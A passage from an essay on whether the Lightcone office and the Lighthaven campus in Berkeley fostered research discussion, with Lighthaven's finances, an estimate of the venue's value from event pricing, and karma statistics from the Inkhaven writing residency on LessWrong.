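Pace had more practical complaints. Running a second site took too much of the team's time, and an office is hard to experiment with once people depend on it. Members also helped each other less than Pace had hoped, and few new projects came from collaborations in the building, except between people who already had a long history together.

So putting researchers under one roof did not reliably produce dense argument. Pace named some exceptions, including the shard theory teams and John Wentworth, who ran exercises there on framing problems. Pace thought these people were really investing in each other. This makes shard theory and natural abstractions weaker examples of research at a distance, because at least some of the shard theory work happened in a Berkeley office, and Wentworth spent time there while he was developing natural abstractions in public.

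Habryka also felt strong social pressure to keep interesting but slightly awkward people out of the office. He gave in to it, and later thought this had probably been a terrible mistake. A forum can exclude people unfairly too, but its users don't have to be good company in person.

Neither Habryka nor Pace argued that online discussion had made the office unnecessary, and the members didn't act as if it had. One commenter on the announcement understood that the organisations in the building had raised money for a new office within a few weeks.

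The team then finished renovating a former inn, now called Lighthaven. Lightcone Infrastructure's *the lighthaven campus is open for bookings* describes seven buildings, with a typical price of $100 to $250 per person per day. When a reader later asked why a campus was a good idea if the office had been a bad one, members of the team said that Lighthaven charges for most things, which they thought had made relations with guests less sycophantic. It also mainly hosts events and has 10 to 20 permanent residents, whereas the office had given more than a hundred people regular access. They considered it more selective, and also less insular because large events bring in people from neighbouring communities. The team had never concluded that meeting in person was unimportant. In January 2023, Pace had asked for something like an ongoing festival with a small office attached, which is close to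 what they built.

By 2025 the Lighthaven campus cost more to run than the LessWrong website but needed less in donations. Lighthaven spent about $3.6 million that year, including $1 million in mortgage interest, and earned about $3.2 million, so donations had to cover roughly $400,000. LessWrong and the other projects used about $1.7 million in donations. On its donation page for 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure puts the support for Lighthaven slightly higher, at around $500,000, and mentions more than 35 programmes and large events.

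The December 2025 appeal calls LessWrong the best-designed site on the internet for truth-seeking discussions. Habryka also guessed that about 1% of the thousand most important conversations in the Bay Area that year, or about ten, had taken place at Lighthaven events, but there is no way to check this. Because the appeal was meant to raise donations, one would not expect it to call either project a mistake.

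Prices are slightly better evidence. For many events in 2024, Lightcone asked the organisers for the most they would pay before choosing their next-best option, then charged halfway between that sum and its own extra cost. On average, organisers valued the venue at twice that cost. At that average, an event that cost $100 to host was worth $200 to its organisers, who paid $150, so the value was 200/150 ≈ 1.33 times the revenue. On 2025 revenue of $3.1 million, that suggests a value of about $4.1 million. But the next-best option was presumably usually another venue, such as a hotel, so the figure measures how much organisers preferred Lighthaven to that venue rather than how much they preferred meeting to writing.

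Inkhaven, the November 2025 writing residency, is more direct evidence of how the forum and the hub affect each other. Habryka called it the first programme to benefit from one team running both a campus and a publishing site. Residents wrote about 212 of that month's 748 LessWrong posts, and theirs averaged 50 points of karma, compared with 27.8 for other posts. They also wrote 11 of the 20 highest-scoring posts, which made a resident's post about three times as likely as anyone else's to reach the top 20 (5.2% against 1.7%). The residents were selected writers who had paid to come, and they may have voted for each other, so the campus can't account for the whole difference. Even so, people gathered in Berkeley made the website livelier for readers everywhere, as one would expect if the hub and the forum are complements.

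Lighthaven may also show that people can get much of what a hub offers without living in one. Screwtape, who runs LessWrong's surveys, argued in *Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven conferences?* (2025) that the people make the gatherings there so good, and that the venue matters less. Many of those people travel to the events and go home afterwards. For the researcher in Warsaw, a week at a conference followed by a year of comments and private messages might be worth nearly as much as a move, and would cost far less. However, one commenter on the December appeal knew of writers who had used a stay at Lighthaven as a first step towards moving to the Bay Area for good.
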